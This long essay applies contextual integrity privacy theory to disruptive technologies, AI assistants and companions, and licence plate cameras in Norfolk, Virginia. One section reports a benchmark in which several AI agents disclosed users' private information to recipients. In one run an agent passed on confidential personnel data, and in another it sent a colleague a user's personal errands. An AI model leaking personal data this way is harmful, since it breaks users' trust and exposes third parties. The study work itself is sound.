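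The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An evaluator judges a technology by the established norms of its context, and then by the values of that context.
2. Those norms and values have authority because they developed together in that context over a long time and came to serve its purposes.
3. A disruptive technology overturns both. For some time the old norms and values no longer guide people, and the new ones have not settled.
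4. The evaluator cannot borrow norms from a similar context, because norms have authority only where they developed. (This is Prégent's objection to judging web searches by the customs of libraries.)
5. When a disruptive technology arrives, the evaluator therefore has nothing to judge it by. The procedure can work only in retrospect, once new norms and values have taken root.

The first premise no longer fully describes Nissenbaum's position. By 2019 she held that an evaluator can assess a practice that has no precursor, so the evaluation can continue even when the norms are lost. The evaluator then doesn't need to borrow norms from elsewhere, and Prégent's fourth premise does little to weaken her position. Prégent anticipates the reply that the procedure could still work because of the evaluation, and answers that a disruptive technology changes the values too. Prégent's argument therefore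 depends on the third premise, and in particular on whether everything the evaluation uses is lost.

Prégent describes the evaluation as resting mainly on the values of the context and says little about effects on individuals. Those effects do not depend on settled norms. If an app shows a violent man where his former wife lives, she is in danger whether or not society has decided what such apps may do.

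In a footnote, Prégent allows that general principles such as fairness, autonomy and equality can help an evaluator notice problems, but holds that they always need adapting to the context. They do need adapting, since equality means one vote each in an election and care according to need in a hospital. However, adapting a principle requires understanding who is doing what to whom, and an evaluator can understand that before any norm has formed. For example, someone who learns that a new door lock shows landlords when their tenants come home at night can see immediately that it gives landlords more power over tenants.

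Contextual ends are more vulnerable, but they often survive because a technology seldom disrupts every part of life. The contraceptive pill upset norms about sex, marriage and women's careers, but the reasons for keeping a prescription confidential remained. They arguably grew stronger, since a young woman who feared that her doctor would tell her parents might not ask for the pill. An evaluator in 1960 could have used the ends of health care to judge what doctors did with prescription information, even while norms about sex were changing.

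Prégent's objection is strongest when a technology creates a new context, as the Web arguably did. Nobody in 1993 could have listed the ends of "the Web", and people who tried would have disagreed. The evaluator can argue for some ends or rely on effects and principles alone, but either way the evaluation loses the part Nissenbaum considers distinctive.

Prégent also finds it unclear, even in ordinary contexts, whether an evaluator should use the values that prevail or those that ought to prevail. Nissenbaum says that American health care aims to relieve suffering and cure illness, but someone could look at how the system is organised and conclude that its dominant values are efficiency and getting drugs to market quickly. The choice matters for disruptive technologies because they can change the prevailing values, and so the standard for judging them. The values that ought to prevail do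 not change with people's habits, but the evaluator has to defend them by argument.

Waiting until norms settle does not avoid this problem. By then the technology will have helped to form the values that people use to judge it, and information may have spread that nobody can take back. To follow Prégent's advice, an evaluator would also need to know in advance which technologies will be disruptive. Prégent concedes that the paper proposes no threshold for disruption and that the existing tests are vague. A company could use that vagueness to claim that its product is too revolutionary to judge.

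Prégent is right that evaluators cannot foresee what a disruptive technology will do. An evaluator in 1993 could have said that secret records of what people read would be bad, but could not have known that advertising networks would compile them. This lack of facts would be just as much of a problem for a theory based on consent or secrecy. It is a good reason to make early judgements narrow and easy to revise.

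### The artificial womb

O'Neill imagines artificial wombs that could nurture a foetus for the whole nine months, to test whether people can judge a change to one of the oldest human practices. Because pregnancy is so old, the evaluator begins with a strong presumption against replacing it. The devices would disrupt many norms, including the norm that women have a special role in bringing up children, and could weaken the bond some parents form with a child before birth.

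O'Neill supposes that the evaluator shares the society's ends. The evaluator could find that some of the disrupted norms obstruct a deeper end, such as equality between men and women. Parents might be able to bond with the child in other ways. If the device also greatly improved the health of parents and infants, the evaluator could approve of it even though it overturned an ancient custom.

O'Neill's example of artificial wombs shows that people can keep some of their ends while giving up the norms that used to serve them, which Prégent's third premise rules out for disruptive technologies. Because she judges a change by the ends people have now, the evaluator doesn't need to know what they will value afterwards. She does not say that artificial wombs would pass.

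This does not fully answer Prégent. After thirty years of artificial wombs, people might think differently about what makes someone a parent, and some might regret a loss that the first evaluators hardly noticed. O'Neill's method gives those opinions no weight in the original decision, but they are a reason to reconsider it later.

The artificial womb example is about much more than information, but a hospital that offered one would also create new flows of personal information.

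- Doctors would read the foetus's heartbeat from sensors. They already monitor pregnancies, so this would be an old practice by new means.
- The clinic would know about the child from the first day. Today many women keep a pregnancy to themselves for the first few months, partly because miscarriage is common then and partly because some employers treat pregnant women badly. The device would break this custom, but the reasons for it would remain, so the clinic should let the parents decide who else is told.
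- The manufacturer might receive a continuous recording of the whole nine months. No norm covers a detailed record of someone's life before birth, held by a company, about a person who cannot yet object. The evaluator would have to start from the effects on the future child.

Deciding that artificial wombs are good for health would not determine whether the manufacturer's recording is acceptable. Prégent asks whether the procedure can judge a technology, but evaluators can often reach firm conclusions about some of its information flows while the rest remain uncertain.

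### Inferred data and raw signals

In 2019 Nissenbaum conceded that her procedure does not cover some technology. She compared companies' data processing to a food chain, in which companies derive higher-order data from lower-order data. A doctor can infer a risk of heart disease from blood pressure, weight and smoking. A data broker can use someone's age, education, wealth and address to put them in the category "rural everlasting", a marketing label for older, poorer and less educated people in the countryside. The broker invented this category, so there was no existing norm about who might learn that a person was in it.

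Companies often argue that if they obtained ordinary data properly, they may do as they like with whatever they infer from it. Nissenbaum replies that a farmer may buy ammonium nitrate fertiliser, but the fact that a bomb's ingredients are harmless separately does not entitle anyone to make one. In 2011 the American government proposed regulating the fertiliser too, by requiring people who bought large amounts to register. Likewise, she argues, what people can infer from ordinary data may justify tighter rules on the data itself. Americans, for example, called for limits on the use of Social Security numbers once they understood how the numbers helped criminals steal identities.

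Raw signals, which Nissenbaum calls data primitives, are even harder. They include the electrical pulse from a mouse click, motion sensor readings and satellite coordinates. She describes a company that makes light and temperature controls for large buildings and could not see how to design privacy into a product that recorded only light, heat and movement. Yet someone who knows which office belongs to whom can use those readings to work out who stays late. In another of her cases, researchers used readings from phones to predict whether the owners had an impulse control disorder.

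Norms apply to information that means something to people, such as a diagnosis or an address. People have no expectations about the output of a gyroscope, so an evaluator who compares the signal with existing norms will find no breach, even if the company collecting it can learn a great deal. The designer may not know what the signal could reveal either, because others may not discover this until years later.

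Nissenbaum writes that changes like these "outpace the capacity to proceed according to the discrete steps" of the procedure. She would still have the evaluator describe the flow by its five parameters and carry out the evaluation as well as current knowledge allows. She calls this messy, uncertain and burdensome, but "an ideal worth striving for".

Even this reduced procedure has a gap, because a raw signal has no clear information type to enter in the description. Nissenbaum and several computer scientists were working on another concept, the origin of data, for cases where the type no longer gives enough protection. In the meantime, an evaluator could enter the most revealing fact that the recipient could realistically infer. For the office sensors, that would be "when each employee is at their desk" instead of "movement". This errs on the side of caution, and an imaginative evaluator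 could make almost any signal look sensitive. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the inference is realistic, such as what companies in the same business already infer.

Nissenbaum argues that rival theories must eventually face the same difficulty. Someone who clicks "agree" to the collection of gyroscope readings has not made a meaningful choice, because they do not know what the readings could show. Those who define privacy as secrecy still have to explain which signals deserve protection, which requires explaining what the signals reveal.

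She ends with principles for the companies that process data. They should open their inferences to inspection, answer for the results, and carry the burden of proving that their computations do no harm and meet the expectations of individuals and society. When no norm exists, an evaluator normally favours neither side at the start, but here the company has to make its case first. Elsewhere in the article she gives a persuasive reason for this, which is that some companies know quite well what they can infer because making such inferences is their business.

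### AI assistants and companions

AI assistants act for a user across several services, and companion apps hold continuing conversations that can resemble a friendship. Researchers disagree about what these products mean for contextual integrity. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in Valencia in March 2026 that brought together 30 experts from universities, industry and government. It reports that whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory "remains contested". Some participants wanted to discard contextual integrity because no settled norms exist for what AI agents do. Others thought its central idea was sound but that researchers had to change how they apply it. The article does not give the number who held each view.

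Jenkins and colleagues give examples of what makes agents difficult. An agent asked to book a restaurant sends the user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a booking, and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address, even though the user won't be eating there. An agent may also infer things from what its user declines or requests, such as something about their health if they refuse a suggested run, or poor eyesight if they often ask it to read messages aloud.

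Existing norms can still help with these awkward cases. People have long given their addresses to restaurants that turned out to be full, and most would expect the restaurant not to keep the addresses. The agent's inferences about the user's eyesight are another example of Nissenbaum's problem of inferred data. For much of an assistant's work, the evaluator can ask what a human secretary could properly have passed on.

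Companions are further from any precedent. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, identify four ways in which AI systems change information flows:

- They collect new types of information. An AI therapist might record a client's facial expressions and tone of voice and infer mental states from them.
- They bring in third parties, such as the company that runs the system.
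- The system is itself a new kind of recipient. Someone may confide in a human therapist partly because the therapist can empathise.
- The terms of the transfer change, for instance because developers cannot easily delete information from a model that they have trained on it.

Register and colleagues want to supplement contextual integrity with the older accounts of privacy as limited access and as control. They have good reason to, because companion apps encourage people to disclose things willingly. Users may feel a rapport with the app and tell it more over time, and companies have an incentive to design for this. On the access account, a user who tells a companion about an affair loses privacy as soon as someone else learns of it, even if the user was happy to tell. On the control account, the user loses privacy by being unable to decide what happens to the information afterwards.

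An evaluator can use most of what these accounts contribute without changing the theory, though adopting the access account in full would contradict Nissenbaum's first thesis, because she denies that an appropriate flow reduces privacy at all. Loss of control counts under autonomy, and the danger that an employee of the company will read the confession counts among the effects on the user. Register and colleagues also ask whether being understood by a machine could itself matter, even if no human ever sees the conversation, which is harder to fit into the theory. They think the answer depends on whether AI systems can understand information or have conscious experience. Contextual integrity has no special answer, but an evaluator can record an AI system as a recipient without settling the question.

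*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing chatbots instead of the theory of contextual integrity. A single chatbot may help with grammar, a legal dispute and a medical worry on the same day, which tempts its developer to apply one privacy rule to everything. Ganesh, More and colleagues examined 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models, along with 11 publicly available tools. Over three quarters of the papers proposed methods for all uses, and all the tools were general too. They recommend separate deployments for uses with very different privacy needs, such as ChatGPT Health and Claude for Healthcare, which keep health conversations apart from others.

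Separate deployments give the evaluator a recognisable context, with purposes and norms that people already understand. They would suit chatbots better than assistants, whose main attraction is combining a user's email, calendar and shopping. People will also keep mentioning their symptoms to the general chatbot.

Nobody at the workshop who wanted to discard the theory seems to have had a replacement ready. For now, it is better to keep the evaluation, apply existing norms wherever an assistant does familiar work, and treat companions as having no settled norm.

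### Testing assistants against norms

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests how well AI agents respect norms when they can access a user's personal apps. Its benchmark, AgentCIBench, has 117 scenarios. Each scenario fills simulated apps with data, including a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and a shop, and gives the agent an everyday task and a recipient. It also lists items the agent must share and items it must not. For instance, an agent asked to send a colleague the office shopping list should leave out the personal items on it.

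Goel and Gurevych wrote 28 starting scenarios by hand, then used software to produce variations. They kept those in which other AI models completed the task and also disclosed something inappropriate. In 75 of the final scenarios the request is vague, in 24 the difficulty is who will receive the message, and in 18 the forbidden items appear alongside the ones the agent needs.

The 15 agents disclosed at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of them did so in more than half. The table gives results for five of the agents, as percentages.

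| Agent | Shared everything it should | Disclosed a forbidden item | Refused or avoided the task | Disclosed a forbidden item when it attempted the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 41.9 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 15.4 | 54.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6 | 91.5 | 0.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 0.0 | 98.3 |

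Skill at the task therefore did not predict discretion. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most likely to share what it should, but also what it shouldn't. GPT-5.4 seemed discreet mainly because it often did nothing.

The agents read the apps' contents as text in this test. When Claude Opus 4.7 had to operate the apps itself, it disclosed forbidden items in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced a message or other result. In one run, a user asked it to tell Nora which tasks remained on a to-do list, and it sent her all twelve, including the user's errands with a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner.

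Goel and Gurevych warn that these rates do not estimate what happens in ordinary use, because they selected scenarios in which other models had already failed. Developers have also released newer models since. The researchers reduced forbidden disclosures by instructing three models to name the recipient, and the norms suited to that recipient, before writing anything. In the tasks the models attempted, the average rate of forbidden disclosures fell from 51.7% to 16.2%. The models also completed more of the tasks, so the instruction did not work simply by making them withhold more.

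Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argued in 2025 that research of this sort leaves out the evaluation. In the works they reviewed, researchers often took norms from statutes or surveys of preferences and then counted departures from them. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that a legal act, such as photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate privacy. They also object that researchers use "context" to mean the task at hand, such as planning a trip, and so ignore the roles, values and purposes of the wider setting. The website privaci.info lists leaving out the evaluation as a misuse of the theory.

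AgentCIBench avoids some of these faults. It penalises an agent for withholding what it should share, and it treats the same item as suitable for one recipient and unsuitable for another. But its lists of forbidden items are set in advance, and the researchers acknowledge that judgements about what to share may vary between cultures, organisations and users. The benchmark tests whether agents follow a given norm but not whether the norm is a good one.

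This hardly matters for many scenarios. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put confidential personnel information about three employees into an update for a colleague, and few people would need a moral argument to see the problem. It matters more when the norm is open to challenge. An assistant that helped a worker compare her pay with her colleagues' would fail a test based on ordinary office norms, although the disclosure might be justified. A benchmark also cannot settle whether an assistant should have access to someone's email, health records and messages at all.

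### Deciding before norms settle

When no norm has settled, an evaluator can recommend a provisional arrangement instead of a final verdict. Suppose a company offers a care home a talking companion for its residents. Lonely residents might enjoy it, but they might also tell it things they would not tell the staff, and nobody has settled who should hear those things.

The home can begin with provisional rules for each flow. The companion may alert a nurse if a resident falls, as long as the resident knows this beforehand. Relatives learn about the conversations only if the resident asks for this. The company may use recordings to repair faults, but not for advertising or to train its models. Nobody receives the software's estimates of a resident's mood until the home has checked their accuracy and considered what staff would do with them. These rules use the flexibility that Nissenbaum sees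 in the five parameters, since the home can change a recipient or a condition without banning the product.

The home can then run a limited trial with perhaps twenty residents who volunteer and can understand what they are agreeing to. It should decide beforehand what would count as failure. One sign would be residents telling the nurses less about their health, which would damage the purpose of the home even if the residents liked the companion. The home should also ask them whether they feel able to stop. A trial lets the evaluator look back at real effects, as Prégent wants, while exposing few people. But a trial with twenty residents will not show what happens if every home in the country has companions and relatives visit less often.

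The home should make the trial as reversible as it can. It should store recordings on a device in the home and delete them on a fixed date. Keeping them out of training is especially important because information is hard to remove from a trained model. The home should also keep its existing visitors and activities, since a custom is hard to restore once the people who maintained it have left. If a disclosure would be both harmful and irreversible, as when a company wants to publish residents' medical histories, the home should refuse without a trial.

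Every provisional rule needs a review date, after which the permission lapses unless someone justifies renewing it. Otherwise the arrangement can become an established norm just because it has lasted, giving the company an unearned presumption in its favor. The home should write down at the outset what it values, such as residents' trust in the nurses and their freedom to keep secrets. Reviewers can then judge the arrangement by this record as well as by what people have since got used to. They may decide that the original values were mistaken, but they will have to argue for changing them.

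AI products may need reviews between the fixed dates. Jenkins and colleagues argue that certifying an agent once is not enough, because it may behave differently after developers update it or connect it to new tools. They ask who should have the power to suspend approval and what evidence should justify renewing it. A simple rule for the care home would be that any update that adds a recipient or a new type of inference suspends the permission until the home has reviewed the update.

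Withdrawing the companion may be harder for the home than these rules suggest, because some residents may have grown attached to it by the review date and losing it would hurt them. The company could use that attachment to argue for renewal. The home should take the residents' distress seriously, and can reduce it by telling them at the start when the trial will end and by withdrawing the companion gradually. The distress is a reason to end the trial carefully, but it does not show that the company should keep the recordings.

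## A complete judgement: automatic licence plate readers

Automatic licence plate readers are cameras that photograph passing cars, with software that reads the number plates. They are an easier case than AI companions because police officers checked plates long before software could, which gives an evaluator older customs to compare them with. The best-known supplier, Flock Safety, has cameras in more than 5,000 cities and towns, according to an advocacy group's count in Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. The cameras are fiercely disputed in the United States. Tokson (2026) reports in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that more than 80 cities have cancelled or declined to renew contracts for such systems.

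Norfolk, Virginia, is a good test case because two local drivers, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city over its cameras, and the lawsuit produced unusually detailed figures.

### A sighting, a photograph and a search

The context is policing, specifically the investigation of crime. According to *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026), the city's police run 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, mostly at busy junctions, in commercial areas and near motorway ramps. They can also use images from 43 cameras in the city run by other owners. The cameras photograph nearly every car that passes in one direction, day and night. The software records each car's plate, make, colour and features such as roof racks and bumper stickers.

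Officers can put a plate on a "hotlist", for example because the car is stolen, and receive an alert when the car passes a camera. They can also search the stored photographs by plate, by a description of the car or by camera. The table compares an officer noticing a car with the two flows that make a search possible.

| Parameter | Officer at the roadside | Camera photographs a car | Officer searches the photographs |
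|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The driver of a car the officer notices | The driver of nearly every passing car | The driver of the car the officer is looking for |
| Sender | The driver, by being in view | The driver, by being in view | The police force that holds the photographs |
| Recipient | One officer | The police force, with Flock storing the images | Any officer with a login, in Norfolk or another Virginia force it shares with |
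| Type of information | The plate, and where the car is now | A dated photograph of the car | Where and when the cameras photographed the car over the past 21 days |
| Transmission principle | The officer happens to be there | Automatic, with no suspicion needed | For a purpose that state law allows, without a warrant |

Virginia's legislature set some of these terms in a law that took effect in July 2025. The law cut the storage period in Norfolk from 30 days to 21 and stopped the city from sharing data with forces outside Virginia. It also limits searches to certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or investigating a crime that officers reasonably suspect has taken place. The driver they search for need not be a suspect. Photographs an officer has downloaded can be kept longer than 21 days.

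In four and a half months of early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The two sides disagree about whether these counts are too high or too low. On average, the system matched each full plate two or three times a day, so a search of the past 21 days would return roughly 40 to 60 sightings. On days with several sightings, consecutive ones averaged 45 to 50 minutes and about three miles apart. The cameras cover only a small part of Norfolk's 1,700 miles of road.

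A plate identifies a car and its registered owner, who may not be driving. But police can often work out who was driving. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supports the plaintiffs, points out that police can combine the sightings with other data to infer people's identities.

### The norms on the road

The law requires drivers to display a plate so that others can identify the car, and any passer-by may read it or write it down. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1983, when it held that drivers on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements from one place to another.

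Another norm allows officers to look up a plate's owner only for a reason connected with their work. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a plate in a police database. When his case reached the Supreme Court in 2021, the judges disagreed about whether he had committed a federal computer crime, but nobody disputed that he had broken his department's rules.

The most important norm here is harder to establish. In the past, police kept no record of where ordinary drivers went. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a phone company had given police 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records without a warrant. The Supreme Court wrote that people expected officers "would not—and indeed, in the main, simply could not" secretly record a car's every movement for a long period.

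Two careful evaluators could disagree about this sentence. One might stress "could not" and conclude that the old limit reflected only expense and effort, as defenders of online court records say about the trip to the courthouse. The other might stress "would not" and look for cases where police could keep such records and people still objected. For example, many Americans were angry in the 1970s when they learned that the FBI had kept files on civil rights and anti-war activists. Their anger supports a norm against watching people who are not suspected of a crime, though the FBI had also chosen its targets for their politics, which Norfolk's cameras do not do.

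A defender could also say that the norm has already changed, since Maryland built a statewide network of plate readers more than fifteen years ago. But most drivers had probably never heard of these systems until recently, so the practice seems to have spread without their accepting it.

### What people say about location data

In *What Is It About Location?*, Martin and Nissenbaum (2020) tested whether people have privacy expectations in public places. About 1,400 people from a nationally representative American panel, in three separate groups, each rated 30 vignettes from −100 ("definitely not OK") to +100 ("definitely OK"). In a typical vignette, the FBI acquired location data from licence plate readers to work out whether someone was at a liquor store. The second group's vignettes also gave the length of tracking, from a few minutes to a year. The third group's added something the tracker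 could infer, such as whether the person had a drinking problem.

| What the vignettes mentioned | Average, all recipients | Average, FBI | Average, commercial service such as Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place only | −28.7 | 0.0 | −47.1 |
| Place and length of tracking | −36.0 | −11.2 | −46.1 |
| Place, length and inference | −46.2 | −35.7 | −46.8 |

Respondents were neutral on average about the FBI learning that someone had been at a particular place. They objected once they read how long it had tracked the person and what it could infer, which fits the distinction between a single sighting and a history. The technology mattered much less. With other details held constant, respondents rated plate readers only 3 to 7 points below social media posts. They most disliked inferences about whether someone voted or attended protests, which they rated at about −50.

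The study does not settle the norm for Norfolk. The respondents judged the FBI rather than a city police force, and no vignette mentioned a crime under investigation. They might accept a search for a kidnapper's van. But they rejected something close to tracking without suspicion, which is the disputed part of the Norfolk system. Martin and Nissenbaum also set aside whether the norms they measured were legitimate.

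Martin and Nissenbaum's results on time should be read with caution. They recount an earlier survey by Matthew Kugler and Lior Strahilevitz, who found that it "barely" mattered to people whether police tracked a car for a day, a week or a month. Martin and Nissenbaum explain their own result by suggesting that people worry about long tracking because of what it reveals. Their article is inconsistent about whether it matters how long a tracker stores the data. It reports that longer storage lowered ratings in a pilot study, but later lists storage as having no significant effect.

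### The breach, stated exactly

On the stronger reading of the norm, the prima facie violation is that Norfolk's police record the whereabouts of drivers they have no reason to suspect, keep the record for 21 days, and let officers retrieve a driver's past movements from it without a warrant. A general charge that "the cameras invade drivers' privacy" would give the city nothing precise to answer.

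Automatic licence plate readers change the type of information from a sighting to a history. They also change the transmission principle, because they record plates without prior suspicion. The recipients change too, from an officer who was there to any authorised officer in the forces that share the data.

Hotlist alerts are not part of the breach. Officers used to carry lists of stolen cars and watch for the plates, and the camera does the same job faster. But the accuracy of the alerts depends on the list and the software. The Institute for Justice, the law firm that represents the plaintiffs, circulates news reports of a misread plate that led to an armed stop.

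An officer who searches for a former girlfriend breaks a different, older norm that requires a job-related reason for a search. No argument about catching criminals can justify such a search, but how often the system makes these searches possible matters when evaluating the system.

### What the courts have asked

In January 2026, Judge Mark Davis ruled for Norfolk. The Fourth Amendment restricts "searches", and he found that using the cameras was not a search because they could not capture the whole of a person's movements. He compared them with two kinds of surveillance that courts had ruled against. The phone records in *Carpenter* gave a man's location an average of 101 times a day, including when he was indoors. In Baltimore, police had used planes that filmed about 90% of the city for some twelve hours a day, and kept the images for 45 days. Davis accepted that a denser network of plate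 readers might one day go too far, but found that Norfolk's had not yet done so.

An evaluator can accept all of this and still find a breach, because under contextual integrity a flow can depart from a norm without revealing all of a person's movements.

The law has also changed since then. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a case about Google location data. WV MetroNews' *Does Chatrie Put Flock Cameras on Constitutional Thin Ice?* (2026) reads the decision as a sign that even fairly short-term tracking of people deserves serious scrutiny. It notes that the Fourth Circuit, which is hearing the appeal in the Norfolk case, will have guidance that was not available to Davis.

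Trial judges have since disagreed. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) describes an Oklahoma deputy who searched for a car for no apparent reason except its California plate, and received a month of records with more than fifty sightings in several states. Judge Sara Hill suppressed the evidence in October and called the system "indiscriminate mass surveillance". A month later, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama found her reasoning unpersuasive and refused to suppress evidence from a similar database. The Oklahoma search returned about as many sightings as a search for Schmidt or Arrington would, but it differed in its geographical reach and in the deputy's lack of an apparent reason. The five parameters record both differences, which a count of sightings would miss.

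In Stanford Law School's *Flock Cameras Divide the Courts*, the law professor Orin Kerr argues that judges can coherently hold either that using the cameras is always a search or that it never is on public roads, but nothing in between. If the answer depended on the number of cameras, police would install just fewer than the limit. A legislature, by contrast, can choose 21 days over 30 without claiming that the Constitution requires either number.

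### What the cameras achieve

Norfolk has to show that its practice is better than what came before, so the evidence about crime is central. The court accepted that the police have used the cameras to find stolen cars, missing people and vehicles that witnesses saw leaving violent crimes, but its account of the facts includes no counts. Jones (2026), in *Convicted NTX burglar argues Flock camera use violated constitutional rights*, describes a Texas man connected to five armed robberies whom police tracked with Flock cameras. A single case can't show whether the police would have caught him without the cameras.

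Better evidence would come from comparing places with and without the cameras. In 2011 the criminologist Cynthia Lum and colleagues published a randomised trial from two neighbouring jurisdictions in northern Virginia. They chose 30 areas with high crime, and officers patrolled half of them with plate readers on their cars. Crime did not fall measurably more there than in the other half. But the trial was small, and it tested whether these patrols deterred crime, not whether a searchable archive from fixed cameras helps detectives solve it.

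Flock published a study in 2024 that credited its technology with helping to solve about 10% of reported crime in the United States. Johnny Nhan, an academic who oversaw the study, later said that police records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful analysis. Tokson notes that defenders also cite research suggesting that plate readers reduce car thefts.

In 2020 California's state auditor found that the Los Angeles police held 320 million plate images, and that 99.9% of them showed vehicles that were not on a hotlist when photographed. The police therefore kept about a thousand images for every match. This does not mean the system failed, since most cars aren't stolen.

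Evaluators could reasonably disagree about how to treat this evidence. One may think that a dated photograph of a getaway car obviously helps detectives, and ask only how much. Another may say that the city was responsible for measuring the benefit and had the data to do it. The presumption favours the second view, but only moderately, because the first is plausible and cases partly confirm it.

### Misuse, and who gains power

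*Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026), written on behalf of Schmidt and Arrington, cites several abuses. A police chief in Kansas used Flock cameras 164 times to track a former girlfriend. State investigators arrested the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, for harassment and stalking, and another officer is accused of tracking a partner. The lawyers chose examples that help their clients, and no one has published a reliable rate of misuse per search. Any count includes only detected abuse, so a low count could mean either little abuse or poor checking.

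Searches can also go beyond what local people would accept even when no officer acts for private reasons. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites a report that a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 cameras nationwide, some of them in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who had had an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her safety, but records later made public showed that his deputies had opened a "death investigation" into the foetus. A driver in Illinois might accept that the local police can see their car, but not that officers enforcing another state's laws can.

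Rules against this are hard to enforce once several police forces hold the data. Cushing reports in *license plate readers*, a series of critical articles, that local officers have run searches for federal agencies that were not allowed direct access.

Flock gains power too. In March 2026 a resident asked the police at the College of William & Mary in Virginia how they shared their camera data. The police chief passed the question to Flock, which sent back scripted talking points that did not directly answer it (Falayi, 2026, *Inside Virginia's city halls, concerns, confusion rise with Flock surveillance protests*). Police who cannot readily explain where their data goes are in a poor position to promise residents that it will go no further. Reason reported that when a college in Illinois tried to cancel its contract, Flock refused, and its technicians cut down the rubbish bags that the college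 had tied over the cameras.

Norfolk's police placed the cameras partly according to rates of violent crime and urgent calls, and partly to make them hard for criminals to avoid. Innocent drivers therefore can't easily avoid them either, and people in high-crime districts have their movements recorded most. People also disagree about whether this is unfair, since those residents have the most to gain if the surveillance works. An evaluator could resolve some of the disagreement by asking the residents what they think, and by checking whether crimes against them are solved more often.

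The effect on free movement is harder to measure. Nobody has shown that people in Norfolk stay away from clinics, mosques or political meetings because of the cameras. But the cameras may shift the balance of power even if people don't change their behaviour. As with the street camera, the observation is one-way, because a city government can search for the cars parked near a protest last week but the protesters can't find out which officers looked.

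### What policing is for

Police forces exist to prevent and solve crimes and to protect people, and a system that finds a kidnapped child directly helps them do this. They also need the public to trust them enough to report crimes, give evidence and stop when told to. In a free society, they are meant to leave people alone unless there is a reason not to. Lawful searches by honest officers may do little damage to public trust, but a woman whose former partner tracks her with police cameras can no longer rely on the police for help.

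Protests, vandalism and cancelled contracts suggest that some forces have lost trust because of the cameras, though they do not show that the protesters are right. As with HIV reporting, two evaluators can agree on the facts and reach different verdicts. One puts detection first and tolerates some mistrust, while the other thinks detection will eventually suffer if witnesses stop coming forward. Norfolk could test the second view by comparing how many witnesses cooperate before and after it installs cameras in a district.

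### The case for and the case against

The strongest defence of Norfolk's system starts from the fact that plates exist to identify cars, and that no one learns anything from a photograph that no one opens. Outside the lawsuit, Norfolk's police never searched for Schmidt or Arrington. Detectives rarely know on the day of a crime which car will matter, so they cannot collect only the useful pictures. Cameras also read every plate, whereas an officer who relies on a hunch may stop people because of their race. The legislature debated the system, limited it and made deliberate misuse a crime, and voters who dislike the result can change it.

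The opponents' best argument is that the record gives the police a new power. They can look up the past journeys of anyone who later displeases them, and a future government can loosen the limits on a network that already exists. Drivers did not choose to be recorded and cannot avoid it without giving up driving. The city has not measured the benefit, and could get much of it from hotlist alerts, which need no archive of innocent people's journeys.

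These arguments are partly about different things. The defence is right that taking a photograph does little harm by itself, and the opponents are right that an archive allows searches that would otherwise be impossible. An evaluator who thinks only searches matter will regulate access to the archive. One who thinks the archive itself is a standing threat will shorten the retention period or abolish the archive, because access rules are easy to relax.

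### How the rules change the verdict

| Storage | Who can search | Permission to search | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes, unless the plate matches a hotlist | One force | None needed, as there is no history | Conforms to the old norm |
| 7 days | Forces in the same state | A judge, except in emergencies | Justified, if a trial confirms the benefit |
| 21 days | Forces in the same state | The officer, for a listed purpose | Norfolk today: not yet justified |
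| 30 days or more | Forces across the country | The officer, for almost any stated reason | Unjustified |

New Hampshire's law comes close to the first row, since it requires police to delete plate records within three minutes unless they match an alert. Police there can catch a stolen car as it passes, but the main loss from such short storage is that they can't search earlier records for a car that witnesses describe the next morning.

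How long records are kept matters mainly because of what they reveal. Twenty-one days contain three Fridays, so the archive can show that someone drives past the same mosque or clinic every week. In a seven-day archive, the same trip appears once and looks like any other errand. If Martin and Nissenbaum are right that people object more to inferences than to storage time itself, cutting 21 days to seven would help more than cutting 30 to 21.

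Sharing the data across the country changes the verdict because it changes the recipients. Within Virginia, the same legislature is responsible for both the officers who search and the people they search for. With national sharing, one state's cameras can help enforce laws that its voters have rejected. Exceptions that let officers everywhere search for stolen cars and abducted children would keep most of the benefit and raise few objections.

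Requiring a warrant before an officer sees the history would deter the worst abuses, because no judge would approve 164 searches for an ex-girlfriend. But it works only if the software blocks access without a warrant, or if somebody regularly compares the search logs with the warrants. Getting a warrant also takes time, so in a kidnapping police should be able to search first and justify it to a judge afterwards. Where detectives have only a description, such as a white van with a roof rack near a bank, a judge could approve a search limited to those streets and that hour.

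Norfolk's current rules fail the 2010 test because the city has not shown that warrantless searches solve crimes that searches with a warrant would miss, and a less intrusive version of the system is available. The verdict is close, since an evaluator who trusts Virginia's audits and penalties, or who ranks solving violent crime well above other ends, could approve the current system on condition that the police publish results. Few could defend the case in the last row of the table, which combines a long history with distant recipients and weak reasons.

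Norfolk could narrow the disagreement with little effort. For each case that the cameras helped to solve, the police could record how old the decisive photograph was and how long a warrant would have taken. If nearly all these photographs were less than a week old, the city would have little reason to keep the other two weeks. If many were older, the case for 21 days would be much stronger.
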